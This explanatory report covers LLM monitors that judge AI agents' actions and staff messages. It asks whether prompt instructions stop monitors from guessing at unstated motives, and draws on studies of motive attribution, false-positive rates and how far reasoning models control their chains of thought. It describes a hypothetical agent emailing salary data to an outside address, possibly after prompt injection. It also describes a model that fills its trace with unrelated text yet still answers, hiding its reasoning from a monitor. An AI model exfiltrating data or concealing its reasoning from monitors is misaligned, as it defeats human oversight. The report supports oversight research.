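# How far prompt instructions can stop LLM monitors from inferring intent

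## What is an LLM monitor, and when does it infer more than it was shown?

An LLM monitor is a large language model (LLM) that reads a record of behaviour, such as a person's messages or another AI system's actions, and returns a verdict on whether it breaks a policy. LLMs are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which read text and write text in response. Companies use LLMs as monitors because staff cannot read everything that needs checking, and because an LLM can apply a rule written in ordinary sentences, while a keyword filter can only match words.

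A monitor's skill with language can also lead it to infer more than it was shown. If it reads that an employee emailed a spreadsheet, it may report that the employee was stealing data, although nothing in the record shows theft. Some operators therefore instruct the monitor in its prompt to judge only what the record shows and not to guess at motives. It is hard to tell whether such an instruction has worked, because a monitor can stop mentioning motives and still flag exactly the same people.

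### Where monitors work

The newest use of LLM monitors is watching AI agents, which are language models that use tools to run commands, edit files and send email with little supervision. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that AI is the more effective way to catch agents' failures in real time at scale, though it adds computing costs and people still have to review what it flags. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an auto mode that routes tool calls through a monitor of this kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the company has extended this mode to most paying users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's own long-running agents and can pause a session and alert the user.

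Content moderation is an older use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models for this purpose, and suggests that a gaming forum could use them to find posts about cheating, or a review site to screen out reviews that look fake. Applying the review site's rule comes close to judging the writer's honesty.

Employers also review staff messages, and Microsoft sells a product for this called Purview Communication Compliance. It scans email, Teams chats and other channels for breaches of company rules or financial regulation. It relies mostly on keywords and conventional machine-learning classifiers, though Microsoft also offers classifiers for Teams that use large language models. Its ready-made categories include "unauthorized disclosure" and "corporate sabotage". A reviewer can identify an unauthorised disclosure by comparing the message with the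 rules on who may see what, but identifying sabotage, in the ordinary sense of the word, requires judging what the person intended.

### What a monitor receives and returns

The operator gives the monitor a system prompt, standing text that sets the task and includes any monitor instruction about what to judge and how. The system prompt usually also contains the policy, meaning the rules themselves. The monitor then receives the record, which is everything it has to judge: messages, tool calls (the commands through which an agent acts), tool outputs (what the software sends back) and sometimes the agent's reasoning. In OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, for instance, the developer puts the policy in the system message and the content to classify in the user message.

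An LLM monitor returns a verdict, which is a label or score. If the monitor is a reasoning model, it first writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, in which it works through the case. It may then write an explanation for whoever reads the result. The gpt-oss-safeguard models put the trace in one channel and the formatted decision in another. The decision can be just a 0 or a 1, or it can include rule numbers, a confidence level and a rationale of one or two sentences.

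Other monitors return a number, which becomes a flag only once the operator has picked a threshold. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) have their monitors write a reasoning trace and then a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They define a monitor as one model paired with one prompt, so the same model with a new prompt counts as a different monitor and needs to be tested again. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that assess an agent's planned steps, uses a monitor prompt that requires written thoughts, a summary of the conclusion and a score from 0 to 100, where 50 means the monitor has no idea. The same prompt instructs the monitor to look for trouble "even if individual steps appear reasonable on the surface", so some monitors look beyond the surface because their operators told them to.

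Researchers call any language model that grades output an LLM judge, and a monitor is one kind of judge. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function:

$$R = P_\theta(X, C)$$

For a monitor, *X* is the record and *C* is the context, including the system prompt and the policy. The symbol θ is the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and *R* is the model's response. The formula does not separate conclusions based on the record from conclusions the model supplied from its training. Both appear in *R*, often in the same sentence.

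### The salary file

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to tidy a shared folder by sorting the files by year and deleting duplicates. The agent lists the folder and moves some files. It then calls its email tool with a salary spreadsheet attached and an address outside the company as the recipient, before finishing the sorting. The only relevant rule in the policy is to flag any transfer of company data to an outside party that the user did not authorise. The monitor flags the case and writes, "The agent leaked salary data under cover of a routine clean-up."

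That sentence runs together three statements that need different kinds of support.

"The agent sent the file to an outside address" is explicit content, because a reader can check it against the tool call, which shows the attachment and the recipient. If the monitor relied on the file name and never saw inside the spreadsheet, it still inferred a little, but about the file's contents rather than anyone's motives.

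*The request did not authorise sending it.* No single line shows this, so the monitor has to compare the request with the tool call under the policy's rule about authorisation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes an action the user authorised from one that merely relates to the user's goal. The request to tidy authorised deleting duplicates. Emptying an old subfolder that the employee never mentioned would relate to tidying but would not be part of the request, and emailing salaries to a stranger is unrelated to tidying. People can disagree about such comparisons, for example over how much "tidy" covers, but they can all read the passages being compared.

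"The sender meant to leak it" is an intent inference, a conclusion about why someone acted or what they mean to do next. Here it is also an unsupported inference, because no passage of the record, read with the policy, justifies it. It is also unclear whether the intent in question is the agent's or that of the employee who gave it the task.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and any of them could explain the salary file case. The agent may have been overeager, finding the payroll firm's address in an old note and sending the file to be helpful. It may have mistaken an outside address for a colleague's. A document in the folder may have contained planted text telling any AI that read it to forward payroll data, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the agent may have been misaligned, meaning that it was pursuing a goal of its own. The tool call is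 the same in all four cases. If the agent was overeager or mistaken, nobody meant to leak anything, and if it was prompt injection, the intent belongs to whoever planted the text. Anthropic blocks the action in every case, so a monitor can reach the right verdict without deciding which explanation is true.

More evidence could change the position. The statement about the employee's intent would be well supported if the record included a message in which the employee offered the salary list to a competitor, and then told the agent to send it to that competitor's address. The statement about the agent would be well supported if its own reasoning described getting the salaries out before anyone noticed. Concealment is also evidence, but its strength varies. Renaming the attachment as holiday photos and deleting the sent email would be substantial evidence, while leaving the email out of the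 closing summary would be very weak evidence, because summaries leave out a good deal. If the agent retried in disguise after being blocked, that would show it was working around the rule, but not what it wanted the file for. A note in the folder naming the address as the company's payroll firm would be evidence against bad intent.

A monitor can use only the evidence that the operator includes in the record. Storf and colleagues remove the agent's reasoning from the record because that reasoning may be illegible, unfaithful to how the model reached its decision, or missing in future systems. Their monitor therefore has only the agent's outward behaviour as evidence of intent.

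An unsupported inference can still be true. The agent in the example may really have been leaking the file, and the monitor may have guessed correctly, but it had no basis for the guess in the record. Not every conclusion about intent is a guess, however. OpenAI's guide includes a sample policy on dangerous challenges for teenagers, including one that involves overdosing on the allergy drug Benadryl. The policy allows the question "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but treats it as a violation if the writer adds "to try the challenge". Because the writer has then stated the purpose, a monitor that repeats it has inferred almost nothing.

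A blanket instruction to ignore intent would therefore go too far. Under the Benadryl policy, the monitor would have to discard words that decide the case. In the salary example, the instruction could make it harder to judge authorisation, which depends on what the employee wanted, as far as the request expresses it. A more careful instruction would tell the monitor to determine what the request permits, report any stated purposes, and not speculate about other motives.

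### What an instruction could constrain

A prompt instruction can target what the monitor reasons about, what it writes in its explanation, or what affects its verdict. Even a careful instruction that works on one of these may not work on the others.

In the salary file example, with the instruction in place, the monitor's explanation now reads, "The agent emailed a salary file to an outside address without authorisation." That explanation is unobjectionable, but the reasoning trace behind it may still contain a paragraph on data theft. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' chains of thought are unrestricted and can contain language that does not reflect the policy they have to interpret. The paragraph on theft may or may not have affected the decision, since a model can write about a motive and still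 decide the case on the rule alone.

A suspicion about motive can also raise the monitor's verdict without appearing in its trace or explanation. Reading the monitor's text will not reveal this, but comparing verdicts can. Suppose an evaluator adds one earlier message to the record, in which the employee complains about losing a promotion, and changes nothing else. The policy has no rule about grievances. If the suspicion score rises from 70 to 90, the grievance raised it, even if the explanation cites something else.

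How much a monitor's verdict and explanation each matter depends on the job. When software blocks an agent's action automatically, the verdict is nearly all that matters, and few people will ever read the explanation. In a review of staff messages, the explanation matters a lot, because an investigator who opens a case labeled "data theft" starts from an accusation. Microsoft replaces the names of senders and recipients with pseudonyms to reduce bias in investigations, and requires a human reviewer to view a message before anyone acts on it. These precautions don't remove a motive that the monitor has already written into the file.

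### Counting the errors

Three measures describe a monitor's errors. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends on how common harmful cases are as well as on the monitor.

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones, so it raises 90 correct flags and misses 10 cases, a false-negative rate of 10%. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 harmless cases, which adds 990 false flags. The total is 1,080 flags, and 90 of them are right:

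$$\text{precision} = \frac{90}{90 + 990} = \frac{90}{1080} \approx 8.3\%$$

A reviewer would open eleven harmless cases for every harmful one because, although the two error rates are equal, harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would leave 99 false flags and raise precision to just under half. Storf and colleagues concentrate on low false-positive rates for this reason. They expect scheming, an agent's covert pursuit of goals its operators did not intend, to be rare, so even a slightly imprecise monitor would overwhelm human auditors with false alarms.

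An instruction against guessing at motives could remove false flags that rest only on a guess. It could also make the monitor miss some harmful conduct, because when each step looks innocent, a suspicion about what the steps are leading to may be the only reason to flag them. A drop in false positives is therefore an improvement only if the false-negative rate, measured on the same cases, has not risen.

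Neither rate measures unsupported inference. The flag on the salary file was correct, so it counts as a success in all of these figures, even though its explanation included a claim the record did not support. A monitor can also raise a false flag without inferring a motive, for example by mistaking a company address for an outside one. To find unsupported inferences, someone has to separately compare the monitor's statements with the record.

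### Four remedies

Operators have four main ways to keep a monitor from inferring more than the record shows, and each changes a different part of the function $R = P_\theta(X, C)$. A monitor instruction adds text to the context *C*, instructing the monitor to judge explicit content against the policy and not to infer unstated motives. Changing the input means shortening or rearranging the record *X* before the monitor reads it, for example by putting it into fixed fields for the request, the recipient and the attachment. Fine-tuning trains the monitor further on example cases with approved verdicts, which changes the weights θ so that following a written policy no longer depends on the prompt alone. A separate classifier takes over some or all of the decision from *P*. It may be a conventional model that learns from labelled examples without receiving the policy, or an activation probe,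 which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text.

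## What do language models infer about intent without being told how?

An instruction not to guess at motives is useful only if monitors would otherwise guess badly. Language models do infer things about people that nobody told them, but these inferences are not always unfavorable. In an experiment about a doctor who reports a colleague's fraud, models attributed less malice to the doctor than human readers did. In another experiment, models wrote about people from three facts each and made up a large part of the text. Monitors also raise many false flags, some of which don't involve intent.

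### The doctor who reported a colleague

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave models a story about a clinic where Dr Schmitt bills an insurer for services that nobody provided. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells no one or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities, or a national newspaper. The story gives no reason for Dr Bauer's choice. The models then rated twelve statements about Dr Bauer's reasons from 1 to 6, with three statements for each of four motives: duty (deontic), a wish to help others (prosocial), self-interest (individualistic), and a wish to harm or humiliate others or make them look bad (competitive). The story and the human ratings come from earlier experiments by Brotzeller and colleagues, with samples of 125 and 742 people.

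The main model was Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, which answered as 200 simulated respondents for each version of the story. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, Gemma rated self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower than people did, and concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher. It rated intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did in every version. When Dr Bauer stayed silent, Gemma rated all four motives lower than people did, including favourable ones such as duty. Four Claude models also rated the whistleblower lower on malice and higher on concern for others than people did, although in some cases the difference in malice was tiny.

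A model may give a low rating for malice because it represents little malice internally. It may also represent malice without reporting it, perhaps because its training discouraged accusing people who report fraud. The second case would be worse in a monitor, because the internal representation can still raise the verdict.

To separate the two, Wu and Shi used linear probes, which are activation probes that look for a single direction in the model's internal activity. They trained one probe per motive on 70 everyday events, each written four times with a different stated motive. They then took the probe's reading and the model's own rating at the same moment, just before the model would output its digit, and put both on a common scale:

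$$I = \frac{s - \mu_0}{\mu_1 - \mu_0}$$

Here *s* is the value for the whistleblower story, $\mu_1$ is the average for texts that state the motive outright, and $\mu_0$ is the average for texts that state its opposite. Wu and Shi treat harm as the opposite of duty, and self-interest as the opposite of concern for others. A score of 1 means that the story registers as strongly as a text that names the motive. When Dr Bauer goes to the compliance office, Gemma's scores are:

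| Motive | Probe reading | Model's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For self-interest and intent to harm, the difference between the model's ratings and the probe readings is within the margin of error, so there is no sign of unreported suspicion. For duty and concern for others, the model reports much more than the probes detect. Its rating for duty is even higher than the rating it gives to texts that explicitly say someone acted from duty.

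The probes can detect malice, since the reading for intent to harm rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt. They could also raise the model's ratings of both malevolent motives to the human level by shifting its internal activity towards malice. But a linear probe picks up only one direction, so the model could still represent malice in some other way when the reading is near zero. Wu and Shi also had access to the internals of only one fairly small model, and the Claude models may reach similar ratings in a different way.

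The human ratings aren't a correct answer either. Nothing in the original story shows why Dr Bauer acted, so a reader who sees spite is making an unsupported inference, and so is a model that sees deep concern for patients. For a monitor, a kind guess can do as much harm as a harsh one. If it assumes that the agent in the salary file example was trying to help the payroll department, it may let the email through. An instruction against guessing at motives would have to curb kind guesses as well as harsh ones.

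### What one sentence about a grudge can do

Three of the twelve rating statements mention malice, so a model has to consider it when giving ratings. Wu and Shi therefore also had Gemma answer in its own words. In a similar story, Stephan, an insurance company employee, learns that colleagues gave customers misleading advice. When 201 people explained the employee's actions, between 8.5% and 16.3% mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, depending on what he did. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version and named such a motive in 0 to 1% of completions.

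Wu and Shi then inserted one sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, and the share rose to between 55% and 93%. A control sentence of similar length, in which Stephan moved an armchair in his apartment, left it at 0 to 7%, so the rise came from the grudge rather than the extra sentence. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sorted the answers without being told which came from people, and its coding of the human answers closely matched the original researchers'.

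This matters for monitors because real records are full of background about people, such as the lost promotion in the earlier example, a quarrel with a colleague or an agent's notes about its user. After reading one such line, a monitor could start to suggest revenge when it never would have otherwise. An investigator may well want to know about a grudge because it can be a motive for harm, but it doesn't show that the person acted on it.

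The result is a limited guide to monitors because the unfinished sentence requires the model to name a motive, whereas a monitor can return a verdict without naming one. Nobody showed the grudge version to people either, and they might have drawn the same conclusion just as often.

The ratings also changed much less than the free text did. In the clinic story, adding a sentence about a grudge raised Gemma's rating of intent to harm by 0.20 on the common scale, about a fifth of the distance between texts that state a kind motive and texts that state malice. The probe reading rose by 0.24. Background of this kind might therefore change a monitor's explanation more than its suspicion score, although Wu and Shi tested neither under a policy. The ratings and probe readings did not always move together. When Wu and Shi had Dr Bauer compete with Dr Schmitt for a position, the model's rating of self-interest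 rose by 0.50, but the probe reading rose by only 0.03.

### From intent to blame

Intent inference would matter less if it did not affect the verdict, and an earlier experiment with the same clinic story gives some reason to think that the two can vary separately. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) reports how five models rated Dr Bauer's moral character as well as the four motives. The models ranked Dr Bauer's choices by moral character in broadly the same order as people did. Yet on average they rated intent to harm 1.07 points lower than people did, and concern for others 1.13 points higher. In four of the five models, ratings of intent to harm were also less strongly linked to ratings of character than they were in people.

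An evaluator who checks only whether a monitor agrees with human reviewers could therefore miss that the two explain people's conduct quite differently. However, Wu and Dreher's result doesn't rule out that motives play a part in the models' judgements. Each model gave all its ratings in a single response, so we can't tell from the data whether one rating influenced another.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested the influence more directly. Their benchmark has 7,639 questions about how much responsibility or blame someone deserves. The answer options are none, low, medium and high. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader knows workers are cleaning inside one and picks it anyway. The best of the 32 models, Grok-4.3, matched the answers of two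 psychology experts 58% of the time.

Yu and colleagues trained probes on five open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters to detect whether the person in the story had acted intentionally. In some models, the probes were right nearly 90% of the time. The researchers then changed each model's internal activity along the direction the probe had found. In all five models, strengthening the signal for intention tended to raise the blame, and weakening it tended to lower it. Intention here means only that someone did the action on purpose. In the salary file example, it would mean that the agent meant to send the email, which is a much weaker claim than that it meant to leak anything.

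A model may be more likely to judge intent when asked about blame than when asked about a written rule, so a monitor with a precise policy could rely less on intent.

### Filling in a person from three facts

Models also add details about people when nobody asks about motives at all. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured this with MirageBench, a benchmark for personalisation, which means tailoring a chatbot's answers to its user. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then sorted the 143,616 resulting claims into four categories:

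- *Grounded* claims restate one of the facts.
- *Reasonable* claims go one common-sense step beyond them.
- *Stereotype* claims rely on what people in that job or group are supposedly like.
- *Fabricated* claims have no basis in the facts.

Sun and colleagues count the stereotyped and fabricated claims as over-inference. Each model over-inferred in 35 to 49% of its claims, and the average was 41.6%. For example, a model might conclude from someone's job as a software engineer that their apartment has a modern, functional design. A human annotator checked 400 of the claims and agreed with Claude about whether they were over-inferences in 95% of cases.

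These percentages come from personalisation tasks, so they are not an estimate of how often monitors invent motives. Describing a stranger's apartment from three facts requires making things up, while a monitor can always find no violation. Even within MirageBench, the rate depended heavily on the task. The models over-inferred in 57.8% of claims about apartments and in 27.0% of claims about gifts, which they could base on a stated hobby. The rate was 39.8% when they had to say what stresses the person most, which was the task closest to judging someone's state of mind.

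The same models did much better when Sun and colleagues asked them to list what they could infer from the facts and to link each inference to evidence. The judge found only 0.7 to 4.6% of those inferences incorrect. Being incorrect may not be quite the same as going beyond the evidence, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. It suggests that over-inference depends heavily on what the model has to produce. A monitor that must write a rationale for every flag may be more likely to go beyond the evidence than one that returns only a label.

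Asking a model afterwards whether it over-inferred intent is a poor way to compare models. Qwen3-8B, which had the highest rate of over-inference at 48.7%, classed only 13.0% of its own claims that way. Kimi-K2.5 reported a higher rate than the judge did, 58.2% against 43.1%. Self-checks were more useful for finding a single model's worst responses, though how well this worked varied by model.

Unsupported claims may also accumulate if a monitor keeps notes on a person across sessions. In a small pilot with two invented people, Sun and colleagues had the models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" in one profile even after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt told the models to retain earlier attributes, which partly explains the growth,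 but a monitor's operator might easily give the same instruction.

### False flags on harmless work

Monitors in use flag a lot of harmless work. Snowflake, a data software company, ran a detector for dangerous activity over its internal records of AI agents at work and reviewed 610 flagged sessions. The reviewers confirmed 21 (about 3.4%), found that 561 were authorised engineering or security work, marked 26 as needing more context, and listed 2 as candidates. Snowflake was reporting on its own product and its own data. Because the reviewers looked only at flagged sessions, the figures give neither a false-positive nor a false-negative rate, and Snowflake warns against reading them as the detector's accuracy in production.

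Most of the flagged sessions were legitimate work that looked like an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. A monitor can make this mistake by flagging a command that attackers also use when it has no evidence that someone authorised it, without inferring anything about the engineer's motives. Snowflake's detector does look for harmful objectives, so guesses about purpose may explain some of the false flags. Preventing the others would require better evidence of authorisation, because an instruction not to guess at motives would not affect them.

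The wording of a record can mislead a monitor in a similar way. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) added misleading hints to exam questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and had a monitor read the reasoning of the models that answered. The monitor often flagged models that discussed a hint and then rejected it, even though this is harmless. The researchers multiplied the share of outputs that the monitor flagged by the share in which the model kept its original answer. The result reached 54.7% for Qwen3-14B, but it is not a false-positive rate because it is a product of two overall rates. The researchers conclude that the monitor reacted more to individual phrases than to what the model finally did.

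False-positive rates can be measured on benchmarks that include known harmless cases, and they vary widely. In *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), a plain monitor built on Gemini-3-Flash flagged two of 193 error-free chains of reasoning (1.04%). That monitor was looking for mistakes in reasoning, which leaves little room for guessing anyone's purpose. The LLM judge in *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching AI agents that go rogue, caught 95.4% of the harmful cases with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. A detector based on fixed patterns had a false-positive rate of 78% on the same test, so replacing a language model with simple rules can make over-flagging much worse.

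Even a 5.6% false-positive rate means many wasted reviews when harm is rare. About 60% of the judge's flags were correct on the *StepShield* test set, where 8.1% of cases were harmful. If only 1% of cases were harmful, as in the earlier example of 10,000 cases, about 15% of its flags would be correct.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the highest of these rates for monitors that are themselves language models. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, they tested 22 models on 1,505 pairs of responses, with one harmful and one harmless response in each pair. They report detailed results for four of the models, all now fairly old. When the prompt asked only whether there was misbehaviour, these four flagged 32 to 41% of the harmless responses and missed 15 to 36% of the harmful ones. Across all 22 models, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary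 use, because many of the harmless responses in the benchmark answer a prompt that contains a harmful request or a temptation to cheat.

Three of the four models raised false alarms most often when judging whether an AI system had exploited a loophole in its task. That judgment often requires deciding what the system was trying to do, so guesses about intent may explain some of the false alarms, though the benchmark cannot separate them from other mistakes.

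Yang, Hu and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that told the monitor to quote its evidence and included the line "Do not speculate beyond provided text". Despite this line, false alarms rose in three of the four models (from 36% to 58% for Gemini-2.5-Flash), while misses fell in all four. The line may not have caused the increase, because the same prompt also told the monitor to look for any feature that could reduce safety and to sort its findings by category and severity.

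## Can an instruction limit what a monitor thinks, or only what it writes?

An instruction such as "Do not speculate beyond provided text" can fail in two ways. The monitor may still speculate in its reasoning trace, or it may leave the speculation out of the trace but still let it make the verdict more severe. When researchers gave reasoning models instructions about their traces, most models failed in the first way. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, follows such instructions much more often. But in one published example, it filled its trace with unrelated text and still answered the question the prompt had told it not to think about.

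Nearly all of this evidence comes from models solving maths and science problems. It shows how far an instruction can change a reasoning trace, but it is only indirect evidence about whether a monitor would stop considering motives.

### Instructions that only reach the answer

Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, built a benchmark of 300 items to test whether models follow instructions while they reason. Each item pairs a maths, science or common-sense question with one instruction about how to write the reasoning. The model has to reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), use only capital letters, or use no commas. Software can check all six, so the results don't depend on another language model's opinion. The score is the share of items on which the model complied:

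$$\text{IFS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i, \hat{y}_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the instruction, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's output, and *g* is 1 if the output follows the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. This is a strict measure, because a model that uses one comma in a long trace scores the same as a model that ignored the instruction.

The test covered six open models with 14 to 671 billion parameters. It excluded closed models such as Claude because their developers did not provide the reasoning traces. Each model answered the same questions under two conditions, one where the instruction applied to the reasoning trace and one where the model had to write its reasoning out again in its main response and the instruction applied to that text. On average, the models complied in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of main responses. A large Qwen3 model had the highest compliance in main responses, at 78.7%,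 but complied in only 25.0% of its traces.

The models often seem to have understood their instructions. When a prompt limited DeepSeek-R1 to fewer than five words of reasoning about 10 + 5, its trace began by noting that "the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words". That sentence already exceeded the limit, and the model then gave the right answer.

Compliance varied a lot by type of instruction. None of the six models wrote any traces in JSON or entirely in capitals, although GPT-OSS-120B used JSON in 75% of its main responses. The language instruction worked best, with every model complying at least 27% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 complying every time. But 14 of the 52 language items asked for English, so a model that ignored the instruction and always reasoned in English would also have scored about 27%. Kwon and colleagues set a word limit that GPT-OSS-120B, which writes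 the shortest traces of the six, meets a fifth of the time without any instruction, so some of the 15.6% may also be accidental.

Better prompting helped only a little. Kwon and colleagues gave three models a prompt that spelled out where the reasoning trace begins and ends, but it made no significant difference. Telling a model that its trace had broken the instruction and letting it try again raised compliance by an average of 16.6 percentage points, but no model reached 45%. Part of that gain came because models wrote less the second time and so met the word limit. Fine-tuning one model on compliant traces also helped, though the model still broke most of the instructions.

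Compliance was also lower on harder questions. Across the five sets of questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its compliance averaged 0.78. This figure is rough because it rests on five points per model, but the correlation stayed positive after the researchers controlled for trace length. If monitors behave similarly, an instruction would be least reliable on the complicated records where an operator most needs it.

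In a related test, *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) told open models to begin their reasoning with the sentence "I am a large language model." None did so reliably. The Qwen3 models often finished reasoning before putting the sentence at the start of their answer. A monitor that treated an instruction not to infer motives in the same way would speculate about them in its reasoning and then leave the speculation out of its written explanation.

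### Control over the trace in 2026

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, a post from March 2026, presents a much larger test called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an existing science, general knowledge, tool-use or programming benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain words, writing only in lowercase, or adding a given word to every sentence. OpenAI ran the test on 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models among them complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. Models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, and then kept breaking it.

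*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether models follow instructions about their reasoning. The tested instruction most like one for a monitor is a ban on certain words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome".

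Several things affected compliance:

- Larger models complied somewhat more often, though the effect tapered off at the largest sizes.
- Models complied less often when they reasoned for longer or worked on harder problems.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, lowered compliance. In one small model trained on maths, it fell by more than a factor of ten over the course of training.
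- Telling models that someone was monitoring their traces raised compliance slightly.

OpenAI also used software to search for prompts that would raise compliance. The search could improve compliance with the instructions used in it, but the gains carried over poorly to new types of instruction. This matters less to the operator of a monitor, who needs only one instruction to work. The operator would still have to test that instruction on their own monitor, because success with one instruction is weak evidence of success with another.

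OpenAI has since reported compliance on CoT-Control in its system cards, the documents on testing and safety that it publishes with new models. The figures start with OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and continue in the GPT-5.5 card, where OpenAI reported that control over the trace had fallen slightly. The latest are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

| System card | Length of the traces compared | Share of traces that followed the instruction |
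|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 10,000 characters | GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.3%, GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 50,000 characters | GPT-5.5 0.2%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.3%, GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 750 to 1,250 tokens | GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7% |

The rows aren't comparable with each other, because longer traces are harder to control and the traces in the last row are much shorter. Within that row, however, the three models wrote traces of similar length, and the difference between the models is very large. That difference appeared across all eight types of instruction and all three question sets for which OpenAI reported results.

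OpenAI doesn't know why Astra has so much more control. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, whereas control decreased in earlier models. The company is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the traces directly. It found that as control increased, so did Astra's ability to answer or act without written reasoning.

Some reasoning models can therefore now follow instructions about their traces, but an operator's monitor may not be the newest model. In the tests for the Astra card, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 Thinking as monitors, and both have much less control over their traces than Astra does. Trace length also matters. A monitor that writes a few hundred words about a single email can follow such instructions more easily than a model that writes 50,000 characters about a physics problem.

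### A forbidden word and a forbidden thought

These tests all concern wording and format, whereas an instruction not to guess at motives prohibits a kind of reasoning. In the salary file example, a monitor could avoid the word "intent" but still write that the agent "took its chance to get the file out". Another monitor might write, "The agent may have intended a leak, but the policy asks only about authorisation, so I will set that aside." A keyword check would pass the first monitor and fail the second, even though the second did what the operator wanted.

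A ban on guessing motives may be easier or harder to follow than the instructions in CoT-Control. An instruction to write in capitals affects every word of a trace, while a monitor with a clear rule about authorisation might never have a reason to mention motives. It could then comply with the ban even if it would fail nearly every task in CoT-Control. But the ban may be harder to follow because the monitor has to recognise speculation when it produces it, whereas "do not use commas" is clear. OpenAI describes its tasks as proxies and accepts that they may overestimate or underestimate how much control models have.

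One instruction in CoT-Control forbids the model to reason about the question at all and tells it to think about anything else. The Astra card shows how three models responded to this instruction when asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse". GPT-5.5 reasoned about whether to comply and then named William Clark, Ronald Reagan's interior secretary, in its trace. GPT-5.6 Sol did much the same in fewer words. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by the window, and then gave the correct answer. The instruction changed everything Astra wrote before the answer but did not stop it from working the answer out.

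This is a single example that OpenAI chose to publish, and the question only requires recalling a fact. Harder tasks may be different, because OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning in unrelated text when a task can't be done without that reasoning. So whether a ban on writing about motives also stops a monitor from inferring them may depend on whether it needs to write to make the inference.

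A monitor can probably make some inferences about motive without writing anything down. Connecting a grudge with a suspicious email takes one step, and the probes that Wu and Shi used could detect a stated motive before the model had produced its rating. Working out what forty harmless-looking tool calls add up to may take many written steps. If so, an instruction that affected only the written trace would block the slower, more careful inferences but not the quick guesses. That would be a bad result, because catching harm spread over many steps depends on the slower inferences. However, this is an extrapolation from maths, trivia and sabotage tests, and monitors may behave differently.

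OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models when it is not allowed to reason in writing. The more a model can do without written reasoning, the less we can tell about what it has inferred from an instruction that governs only its trace.

The GPT-5.5 card describes one experiment with an actual monitor instruction. A model answered health questions, some with an extra field of evidence, and a monitor read the model's trace to judge whether it had used that evidence. The monitor's prompt included the correct answer. Sometimes the model considered that answer but chose another, and the monitor still flagged it. OpenAI therefore tried prompts that told the monitor to identify the model's most likely final answer and judge only by that.

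The new prompts reduced false flags only to a limited extent, and OpenAI doesn't say by how much. OpenAI thinks the correct answer in the monitor's prompt influenced it too strongly. This experiment is closer to a ban on guessing at motives than any test with capital letters, because the instruction told the monitor what to base its verdict on, though it concerned answers rather than motives. The affected cases were rare.

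### The paired-cue test

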